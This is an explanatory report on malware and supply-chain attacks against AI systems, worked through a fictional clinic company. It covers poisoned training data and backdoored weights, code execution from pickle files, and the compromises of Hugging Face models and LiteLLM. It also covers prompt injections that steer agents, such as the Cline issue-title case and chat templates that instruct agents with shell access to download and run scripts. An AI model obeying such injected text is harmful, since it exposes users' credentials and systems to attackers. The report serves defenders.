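# Malware against AI systems: how it works, what it costs organisations and how the law responds

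## What malware can reach in an AI system

Malware is software made to damage, spy on or take control of a computer without its owner's consent. It reaches AI systems mainly because they run on servers, as other programs do, and hold passwords and records that criminals already know how to sell. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that AI is software and so inherits many weaknesses of the software supply chain. AI development also adds dependencies that other software lacks, including training data, models from outside developers and plugins for those models. IBM (2026) found in its study of breach costs that more than 20% of organisations had reported a breach targeting AI models or applications.

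An AI system is built around a model, which in practice is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, and the training pipeline is the data, code and machines used to produce the trained model. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* divides an AI system into data, models, software, hardware and third-party services, and warns that each part may contain weaknesses an attacker can use. It is the New Zealand edition of guidance from eight governments' security agencies, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published first.

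### One organisation, from download to agent

Larkfield Clinics is a fictional company with a dozen outpatient clinics and a small software team. It wants a model that drafts replies to patients' messages but cannot afford to train one from scratch.

An engineer at Larkfield picks an open model, one whose weights anybody may download, from a public repository such as Hugging Face. To load it, the engineer also installs other people's software from a package registry, a public store of software components such as PyPI or npm. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the normal workflow as finding a model, installing the packages, loading the model, checking that it fits, fine-tuning it and deploying it. Larkfield has put almost nothing of its own into the system yet, but the engineer's laptop holds access keys to the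 company's cloud account, and both the model file and the packages can run code on that laptop. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software or files they trust and install. Some attackers publish packages whose names differ from real ones by a single typo, and others take over a real package. In 2024, according to NCSC-NZ, people who installed a compromised AI library also got cryptocurrency-mining malware.

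Larkfield then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the company's own data, in this case six years of patients' messages and staff answers. To do this, it copies the messages into one store, beside rented machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Keeping everything together makes training easier, but it also makes theft easier. A credential stealer, malware that collects passwords, access keys and tokens and sends them to an attacker, could take the keys to the store if it ran on the training machines. Malicious code with permission to write there could also swap one checkpoint for another, encrypt the files, or run someone else's jobs on the GPUs.

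Once the model is in use, the clinics' software reaches it through an AI gateway, which routes an organisation's requests to several AI providers and holds the keys to their services. Larkfield's gateway sends difficult messages to two commercial models and the rest to Larkfield's own, so every patient's message and every draft answer passes through the gateway. Anyone who controls Larkfield's build pipeline, the automated system (often called CI/CD) that tests, packages and publishes its software, can change what every clinic runs.

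The last target is an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by running tools such as a shell, a browser or a database client. Larkfield's agent reads the shared inbox, looks up appointments, moves bookings and sends replies. Malicious code can arrive with a tool that someone installs for the agent, and an email can steer the agent without containing any code. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who hijacks a model can do anything that direct access to its tools would allow.

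The system's outputs are also an asset, though easily overlooked. If a wrong reply harms a patient, a court may ask whether Larkfield owed that patient a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone. If the patient lost only money, the claim may fail under the economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage.

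### Malware, poisoning and prompt injection

If the agent starts sending patients a link to a fake payment page, the problem could have three different causes, and the repair depends on which one it is.

Ordinary malware may be running on the gateway's server and adding the link to outgoing replies without changing the model. Investigators can look for a strange process, a changed file or an unexplained network connection. If they rebuild the server from clean copies, block the route the malware used to get in and replace the keys the server held, the link should stop appearing.

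Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It leaves no malicious program to find. An attacker might have slipped doctored answers into Larkfield's message archive, so that the model learned to add the link whenever a patient mentions an invoice. Behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears is called a backdoor, though in ordinary software the word means a hidden way in. An attacker can also poison training data without touching Larkfield's archive. NIST describes datasets that publishers distribute as lists of web addresses, where an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace their content. Attackers can also tamper with a model and offer it for download, and NIST cites research in which such backdoors persisted after the next user fine-tuned the model. Rebuilding the server does not remove the backdoor, because the copy of the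 model that Larkfield restores also contains it.

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. It can leave both the software and the weights unchanged. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview; at Larkfield the line would be in an email from a supposed patient. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model marks one stretch as a command and another as content. SQL injection exploited a similar confusion in databases, and developers learned to prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the same way. Deleting the email may be enough to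 stop the link, unless the agent has already saved the instruction somewhere it will read again.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware. They call it promptware, meaning text, images or audio that misuse an application's permissions through its model. They describe seven stages, from getting in, through persisting and spreading, to theft or sabotage. Among 36 studies and incidents, they count at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages (the abstract's figure; the introduction has 15). They are right that the damage can look the same, but the older division between prompt injection and malware seems more useful for someone cleaning up. A scanner that looks for malicious programs may miss an ordinary-looking sentence, and replacing the model does not remove that sentence.

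A single file or dataset can also contain attacks from more than one category. A model file can contain both a malicious program and a backdoor in its weights, and a check that finds the program may miss the backdoor. Poisoned data can contain an injected instruction.

An incident at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, involved both the text given to an AI model and the software around it. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up a model in December 2025 to sort incoming reports on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and let it run shell commands. Anyone could file a report and put instructions in its title. The sorting job had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (files kept for reuse between automated jobs) with the nightly release job, which had access to the publishing credentials. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness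 on 1 January 2026. Cline acted only after Khan made it public on 9 February, but it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program that Cline had never meant to ship. The package stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying a post on the grith.ai blog, puts the downloads at about 4,000. The blog's account is that the attacker got the token by injecting a prompt. Cline describes how the flaw could have given access to its publishing secrets, without saying outright that the intruder took that route. The payload was harmless, but a credential stealer in the same place would have turned a sentence in a bug report into ordinary malware on developers' machines. (Cline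 also writes of "cache poisoning", which has nothing to do with data poisoning: no model learned anything from the cache.)

Malware can also use the AI tools on a victim's machine. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* describes malicious versions of the Nx packages that stole tokens and keys and used victims' AI tools to search for sensitive data.

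### What makes AI systems unusual targets

Many AI models are saved in pickle, a Python file format that stores steps for rebuilding an object. Python carries out those steps when someone opens the file, so an attacker can add a step that runs malicious code. The engineer at Larkfield may see a model that loads and answers normally while the extra code runs with the engineer's permissions. NCSC-NZ also describes malware hidden in pieces inside a model's weights or metadata, where antivirus software may not look. Code that runs with the model then puts the pieces together.

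Gateways hold an unusually large number of keys in one place. After attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway package, Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Google team that tracks attackers, warned in May 2026 that the victims' AI keys could be exposed in large numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) covers a later report from the same team, which watched one criminal group collect credentials to AI tools and sell them to others. The team also found a server whose operators were managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense is called LLMjacking. Google's team also raises the possibility that an intruder may instead stay and use the victim's internal models to find and collect confidential documents.

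An AI system's GPUs are expensive to buy or rent, so attackers have reason to steal access to them even when the system's data has little value. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to start high-performance GPU machines on a victim's account. Google's researchers suspect an alleged China-linked group of running open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, beyond the monitoring that commercial AI providers apply. Ransomware that encrypts model files exploits the cost of computing too, because an owner without a backup has to pay to train the model again.

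An owner can inspect a model whose weights have been altered and see nothing wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says in *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that tampering with a few weights in transfer or storage might cause little noticeable effect. Testing the model is weak protection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that backdoors survive standard functional testing and may activate only on rare inputs, so Larkfield could test ten thousand messages and never hit the trigger. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would show whether the download matches what the publisher released, but not whether the publisher's own copy was sound.

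Thieves also want model weights. Infosecurity Magazine describes extortion gangs that stole models, prompts and source code in the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

### How intruders usually get in

Most known intrusions use simpler methods than these. In early 2026, attackers targeted the software around the leading models, using supply-chain methods much older than the models themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no breakthrough against the models' core security in that period.

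IBM's 2026 figures give limited support to the view that trouble rarely starts with the model. Joos (2026), writing for the news site The Decoder, reports that 92% of the companies with an AI-related incident lacked adequate access controls, and that it made almost no difference whether they ran open or proprietary models. In about one in five cases, attackers got in through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. That share is well short of a majority, so it does not establish the claim on its own. The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of unaffected companies that also lacked adequate access controls.

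Figures for breaches in general are firmer, though they are not broken down for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of breaches in the latest yearly report from Verizon, the US telecoms company, began with an exploited software vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) adds that vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years, and dates the incidents to between November 2024 and October 2025. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* instead puts identity compromise, such as stolen tokens and tricked staff, behind 83% of cases in the second half of 2025. The two figures probably measure different things. Verizon counts how the intruder first got in, across all kinds of network, while Google looks at cloud customers and at what made the compromise possible.

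Larkfield is therefore more likely to be attacked through a leaked cloud key or an unpatched gateway than through a poisoned dataset. It is hard to say how much more likely, because any count of known cases will understate poisoning. Victims tend to notice a huge GPU bill, but a good backdoor goes undetected. NCSC-NZ cites earlier joint reporting that attackers are already poisoning training data.

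| Route of entry | Where it would strike at Larkfield | Assets it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Model file that runs code on opening | Engineer's laptop, training machines | Credentials, patient data, weights, computing power |
| Malicious package or agent tool | Laptop, gateway, build pipeline, agent | Provider keys, publishing credentials, patient data, computing power |
| Stolen credential | Cloud account, gateway, build pipeline | Computing power, money spent on AI providers, patient data, weights |
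| Unpatched or exposed server | Gateway, training machines | Provider keys, message traffic, weights, computing power |
| Altered training data or weights | Downloaded model, message archive | Weights, and through them the outputs |
| Injected text | Agent's inbox | Outputs, and whatever the agent's tools can reach |

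## Checking model files before loading them

The downloaded model is one of the first outside files that Larkfield's engineer opens, and a malicious one could let an attacker steal the company's cloud keys before the company has trained anything. The danger depends partly on the file's format and the other files that come with it. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder that holds the weights, settings, documentation and sometimes scripts.

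### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Python's pickle module rebuilds an object by following the instructions in the file in order. It keeps the unfinished pieces on a stack, a pile that instructions add to or take from at the top. Most instructions only put a number on the pile or join some items into a list. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to two other kinds, one that imports a function by name and one that calls that function with inputs that the file also supplies.

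Pickle has to import and call functions to load even an ordinary model. The model's weights are stored in tensors, which are grids of numbers, and pickle has no built-in instruction for making a tensor. The library that defines tensors therefore specifies a function that can rebuild them. Saving the model writes the function's name and inputs into the file, and loading the file imports and calls the function. Pickle does not check that the function has anything to do with models, so an attacker can name the function that passes commands to the operating system and supply a command as its input. Python runs that command while the model is still loading, so testing the model afterwards is too late to prevent the attack.

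A model file's name may not reveal that it contains pickle data. The security company ReversingLabs points out that models saved with PyTorch, the main software library for building them, are basically zipped pickle files. Their names usually have endings such as .pt or .bin.

Pickle is still common, though apparently less so among new models. Kellas and colleagues counted formats ten times over about two years in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last count, in March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%, but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier figure includes older models that people still download, so the share has not necessarily dropped from 45% to 9%. Larkfield is most likely to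 encounter pickle in an older or more specialised model.

### What a safer format leaves open

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as an alternative. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of how to arrange them. It contains no instructions to call functions. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits. The loader rejects any file that contains anything beyond the weights it declares.

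GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, stores data too, but the programs that read it ignore anything after the last block of weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes an attacker who used that space. A scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026 found five malicious GGUF models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The word "victims" in the title is an overstatement, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Two of the five models had a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely hidden after the weights.

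The hidden program could not start by itself, so the attacker used the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The attacker added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command, and a user who ran the command would unpack and start the program. The templates of the other three models contained prompt injections. When a trigger phrase appeared, the template inserted an instruction for any agent with shell access to download and run a script. Models in the safetensors format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, so switching to that format does not remove this risk.

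Some repositories also contain Python code that runs during loading. A model with an unusual design may need it because the standard library cannot build the model from a settings file alone. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. The code then has all the user's permissions and can alter the weights as it loads them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Refusing all of it would rule out few models for Larkfield, but one of them is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open model. Skills for AI agents can include similar scripts.

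A malicious model doesn't need to contain any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), summarising research by the security company JFrog, describes a fake Llama model from November 2026 whose settings file pointed to malicious Python code. Anyone who loaded it with custom code allowed would have run a credential stealer before the software read any weights. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), published in October by the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a similar trick using mass-produced copies of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency.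 One of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A company like Larkfield, with six years of patients' messages to clean before training, would have had good reason to download it.

On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a copy under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) gives the fullest account. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The instructions differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a batch file on Windows, or a Python script called loader.py on other systems.

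The script began with decoy code that printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested a routine file integrity check. That function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could change the attack without touching the repository. On Linux and macOS this step failed without an error message. On Windows it downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights and exempted the malware from Microsoft's antivirus software. The second script then started the malware through a scheduled task disguised as a browser update, and deleted the task afterwards.

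The last stage was a credential stealer. It took passwords and session cookies saved in browsers, as well as Discord tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for remote servers, and it captured the screen. It also checked for virtual machines and analysts' tools, and tried to turn off the Windows features that record suspicious behaviour.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody has published how many people ran the script, and the number could be a tiny fraction of the downloads. Hugging Face removed the fake repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded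 six repositories on 24 April, named after popular models and containing nearly the same loader.

A scan of the weights alone would have missed this attack, because the malware was never in them. Choosing safetensors or leaving `trust_remote_code` off would not have helped either, because the victims ran the script themselves. HiddenLayer's first notice told those who had run it to disconnect the machine, replace their credentials and run a full antivirus scan. The longer report advises wiping the machine instead of trying to clean it, which seems safer given how much of the malware was built to hide from security software. It also advises against logging in to anything from the machine before the wipe, and recommends treating browser sessions as stolen even if the browser had saved no passwords, because a stolen session cookie can get past two-factor authentication.

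### Five checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, and each later one deals with some of what the earlier ones let through.

| Check | What it stops | What it misses | Cost in usable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the publisher | Lookalike repositories | Hijacked accounts | Models from people nobody can identify |
| Prefer a data-only format | Code that runs when the weights open | Scripts, chat templates, backdoors | Models published only as pickle |
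| Scan the files | Recognisable attacks in pickle files | Most scripts beside the weights, some new attacks | Harmless models rejected after false alarms |
| Use a restricted loader | Calls to functions outside an approved list | Scripts, misuse of approved functions | 20% to 38% of harmless pickle models in one test |
| Load in isolation | Theft of keys and data from other systems | Backdoors, malware that stays quiet | Almost none, but it takes staff time |

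**Verifying the publisher** would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter. The genuine model is on OpenAI's *privacy-filter* page, under the account name "openai", and comes in safetensors format. Larkfield's engineer should reach a repository from the publisher's own website, because the links inside a fake repository can all be real. Likes, downloads and trending lists are poor evidence that a repository is genuine.

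A real account can still publish a bad file if someone steals its password. The hub itself is also a target. Hugging Face suffered a breach in July 2026, although Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models. An engineer who has checked one version should keep loading exactly that version. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker uploaded the two GGUF models with the hidden program on 22 and 24 November but did not rewrite their templates until the 26th. Someone who inspected a template on the 24th and downloaded the latest version on the 27th would have got a different template. Faisal adds that Hugging Face disabled the five models, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

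**Data-only formats are preferable.** Many repositories offer the same weights in both pickle and safetensors, so an engineer can avoid pickle by downloading only the safetensors file. Where there is no such choice, avoiding pickle can rule out popular models. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face existed only as pickle. The loss is smaller for newer models. Only 9.3% of the repositories that Qin and colleagues counted contained any pickle files, so at most that share could be pickle-only.

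**Scanning the files.** Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it imports with lists of dangerous or permitted ones. This is quick but crude, because some functions appear in both attacks and ordinary models. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own tool, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught every attack in the files it could read but flagged 28.7% of the harmless models. Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless models. ModelScan flagged only 4.9%, but it classified 7 malicious models as safe and failed to finish scanning about a fifth of the collection.

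DITTO follows the instructions in a model file as PyTorch or another loading library would, but records the dangerous ones instead of running them. It then uses a language model to check whether the function calls in the relevant part of that record make sense for rebuilding a model. DITTO caught all 92 attacks and raised an average of seven false alarms over three runs, or 0.7% of the harmless models. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect scanner, was 0.966, against 0.776 for the best existing scanner. It took about four seconds per model, while the others took a quarter of a second or less.

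Those results probably overstate DITTO's performance somewhat. Qin's team took 715 of the 1,051 test files from its own study of where existing scanners fail, including 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. The results also depend on which language model does the judging. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 attacks, mostly harmless demonstrations, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes.

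When attacks are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than there are real attacks. If one pickle model in 10,000 were malicious (an illustrative guess), DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms for every real attack, and PickleScan nearly 2,900. An engineer who sees that many warnings will probably start ignoring them. A model without a warning may also not have been scanned properly. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle models in popular repositories for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, so models marked "not scanned" need a different response from those marked "clean".

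Attackers can also evade scanners, so even a clean result leaves some risk. The usual tools mostly look at model files, and when Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them on repositories with custom code, none reported anything in the code that would run during loading. Larkfield therefore needs someone to read those scripts, or it has to do without the model.

A **restricted loader** lets a pickle file call only functions on an approved list as it loads, whereas a scanner only assesses the file beforehand. PyTorch has had one, called the weights-only unpickler, since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 15.4% contained at least one model this loader would reject. Some libraries switch it off so that their models will load, so the engineer needs to check that it is running.

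PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model of that type needs, and blocks the rest. If a file imports a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall replaces it with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds, and the checks added little to loading time.

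In tests on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, PyTorch's loader and PickleBall both blocked every malicious model. PyTorch's loader accepted 157 of the harmless models (62.3%), and PickleBall accepted 201 (79.8%). On the same files, the scanner ModelScan missed nine malicious models, and a second scanner, ModelTracer, missed 40.

For someone choosing a model, the library it comes from matters more than the averages. PyTorch's loader accepted every harmless model from twelve of the libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall rejected 51 harmless models, 44 of them from two versions of YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images. Larkfield wants a language model, so the rejections might not affect it, but a company that uses YOLO to read X-rays could find either loader nearly useless.

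Blocking all 84 models is a strong result, but most came from earlier research that had already detected them, and Qin and colleagues later inspected one and found it harmless. An attacker might also combine approved functions to do damage. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on these loaders, but left the question open.

**Load in isolation.** The last check is for malware that the others have missed. The engineer opens the model on a machine that holds no keys or patient data and that Larkfield can wipe afterwards. The credential stealer in the fake Llama model would have found nothing useful on such a machine, because it searched the system it ran on for secrets, including the access token that a program receives when it runs on a shared cluster of servers.

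A malicious model can still send out stolen data if the machine's network access is limited to Hugging Face. The fake Llama model sent what it stole to a Hugging Face repository, and *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious software package from April that stored stolen data in private datasets there. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from the site but not upload to it. Copying the files to the machine and then disconnecting it is simpler, and works for any model that does not need to fetch more files when it starts.

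A trial run that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model is safe, because malware like that in the Privacy Filter case checks for virtual machines and may do nothing when it finds one. An isolated machine is more useful for converting a model. The engineer can open a pickle file there once, save the weights as safetensors, take only the new file out and wipe the machine. The conversion removes the pickle instructions but not any backdoor in the weights.

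### Models hidden inside packages

All five checks depend on somebody knowing that a model is about to load. In May 2025 ReversingLabs found three packages on PyPI that posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services but contained no such tools. Two of them included a PyTorch model with a credential stealer inside, and the package loaded the model automatically when someone installed it. The stealer collected the user's name, network address and employer, along with the settings file of Git, a program developers use to track changes to code. The packages were available for less than a day and had about 1,600 downloads. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) independently describes the same attack.

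ReversingLabs thinks the attacker chose a model file because security tools were only beginning to check model files for code. PyTorch's restricted loader offers limited protection, since a package that opens its own model can do so without the restrictions. Larkfield's engineer could check every model the team deliberately downloads and still run this one by installing a package that contains it.

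## Finding and removing malicious software packages

A package can carry malware even when its name is spelled correctly and its publisher is honest. In 2026 attackers twice put a credential stealer into LiteLLM, a genuine Python package that lets programs call more than 100 AI services through one interface. Many organisations run it as their AI gateway. Suppose Larkfield does too, and its build pipeline installs the newest version every night.

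The first attack came in March. LiteLLM then tightened its release process, and in October an attacker used that process to publish another malicious version.

### March: a security scanner and a stolen token

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, a tool that scans software for known weaknesses. According to the internet company Akamai, attackers had exploited a badly configured automated job in Trivy's GitHub project and stolen an access token. Three weeks later, on 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used that token against Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group published a malicious Trivy release and changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build system. A project that specified an older version by its label could therefore also get the malicious code.

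The attackers obtained a token for publishing on PyPI from LiteLLM's build pipeline. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the loss of the token to Trivy, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the same. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's official release process. Version 1.82.8 followed within 13 minutes, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

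Both versions contained a credential stealer. According to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd*, it collected AI and cloud keys, SSH keys for remote servers, database passwords, build-pipeline secrets and cryptocurrency wallets. The stealer encrypted the data and sent it to a web address that resembled a real company's. Three days later, the same campaign reached the Python package of Telnyx, a communications company. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through npm packages and tools from the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI describes a cycle in which credentials stolen from one project's developers let the attackers into the next.

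Users who looked for a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page may not have found one. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, noted at 13:03 UTC in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the owner's account had closed the public report as "not planned". Hundreds of bots were also flooding the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the author's accounts.

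### How long the March versions were available

Published figures for how long the two malicious LiteLLM versions were available range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which blocked further downloads. Willison (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

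PyPI's figure for the time to quarantine is the most credible, because PyPI imposed the quarantine. It received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 40 or 46 minutes would have come before that report. The download counts differ mainly because they cover different periods. Hnyk's count works out at about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780.

LiteLLM also tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. That period seems to include a safety margin, which is sensible because an organisation's own cache can keep supplying a package after PyPI has blocked it. Larkfield should search the longer period, but use PyPI's figure if asked how long the malware was publicly available.

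The number of victims is much less certain. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says in its summary only that the releases "may have exposed" credentials from that many organisations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* repeated the figure a few days later, in a report on leaked data. Download counts don't show how many organisations were affected, since one build server may fetch the same package many times a day. The figure of 2,500 is better read as the number of organisations whose credentials were at risk than as a count of break-ins. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, did suffer a breach and now faces lawsuits.

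### October: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials and built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks. It also began signing its Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The next attack began elsewhere, in an experimental tool for running agents.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's final account. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM saved a settings file containing the tool's master key to a public GitHub repository. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, which still worked 136 days later.

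The tool also held a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's permissions. GitHub treated the token as if it had already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not require a second check before sensitive changes. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives most of the times below.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
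|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key, hides it and does not revoke it |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to take the owner's GitHub token, then steals two engineers' tokens through automated jobs and deletes the records of those jobs |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides protections and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI" |
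| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Infected Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release jobs |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

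The new release process did slow the attacker down. The attacker first tried to get the pipeline change approved in the normal way and, when that failed, used the owner's token to switch the restriction off. A release also normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to ship fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the original rule anyway. They are probably right that relaxing the rule did not decide the outcome, but if the attacker had needed to remove it, that would have left another entry in the audit log for someone to notice.

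Wiz estimated that the October upload was downloaded about 49,000 times during roughly two hours on PyPI (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach, which is consistent with LLMjacking. After the March attack, Wiz had seen attackers start checking stolen secrets within as little as 24 hours (Williams, 2026, *AI Autopsy*). An organisation that planned to replace its keys the next morning would have been too late in October, though two incidents are too few to show a trend.

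By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through version 1.107.0. Neely (2026) adds in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody knew how many systems had installed that version.

### Why the signature was valid and the malware always ran

A signature shows who signed a file and whether anybody has changed it since. In October LiteLLM's own pipeline built the malicious version from the lookalike repository and signed it, so the signature was genuine. The March files passed their checks for a similar reason. A Python package lists its files with a checksum for each, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers had listed their malicious file correctly. They had published the package with real credentials, so the checks had no later tampering to detect.

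LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the October attack, and in mid-November it stopped using a stored signing key. Attackers now have no stored key to steal, but the change would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that signed releases.

The malware could also run on machines where no program ever used LiteLLM. Every time Python starts, it reads certain files, including those ending in .pth. These list where to look for packages, but they can also contain a line of code, which Python runs. In March, version 1.82.7 ran its malware only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, so its malware ran whenever any Python program started.

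The October version used the same trick, which *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls a startup hook. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two hooks, one for the stealer and one for a backdoor into the machine. If Larkfield had LiteLLM on a data analyst's laptop only because another tool required it, the stealer would still start when the analyst ran an unrelated Python script.

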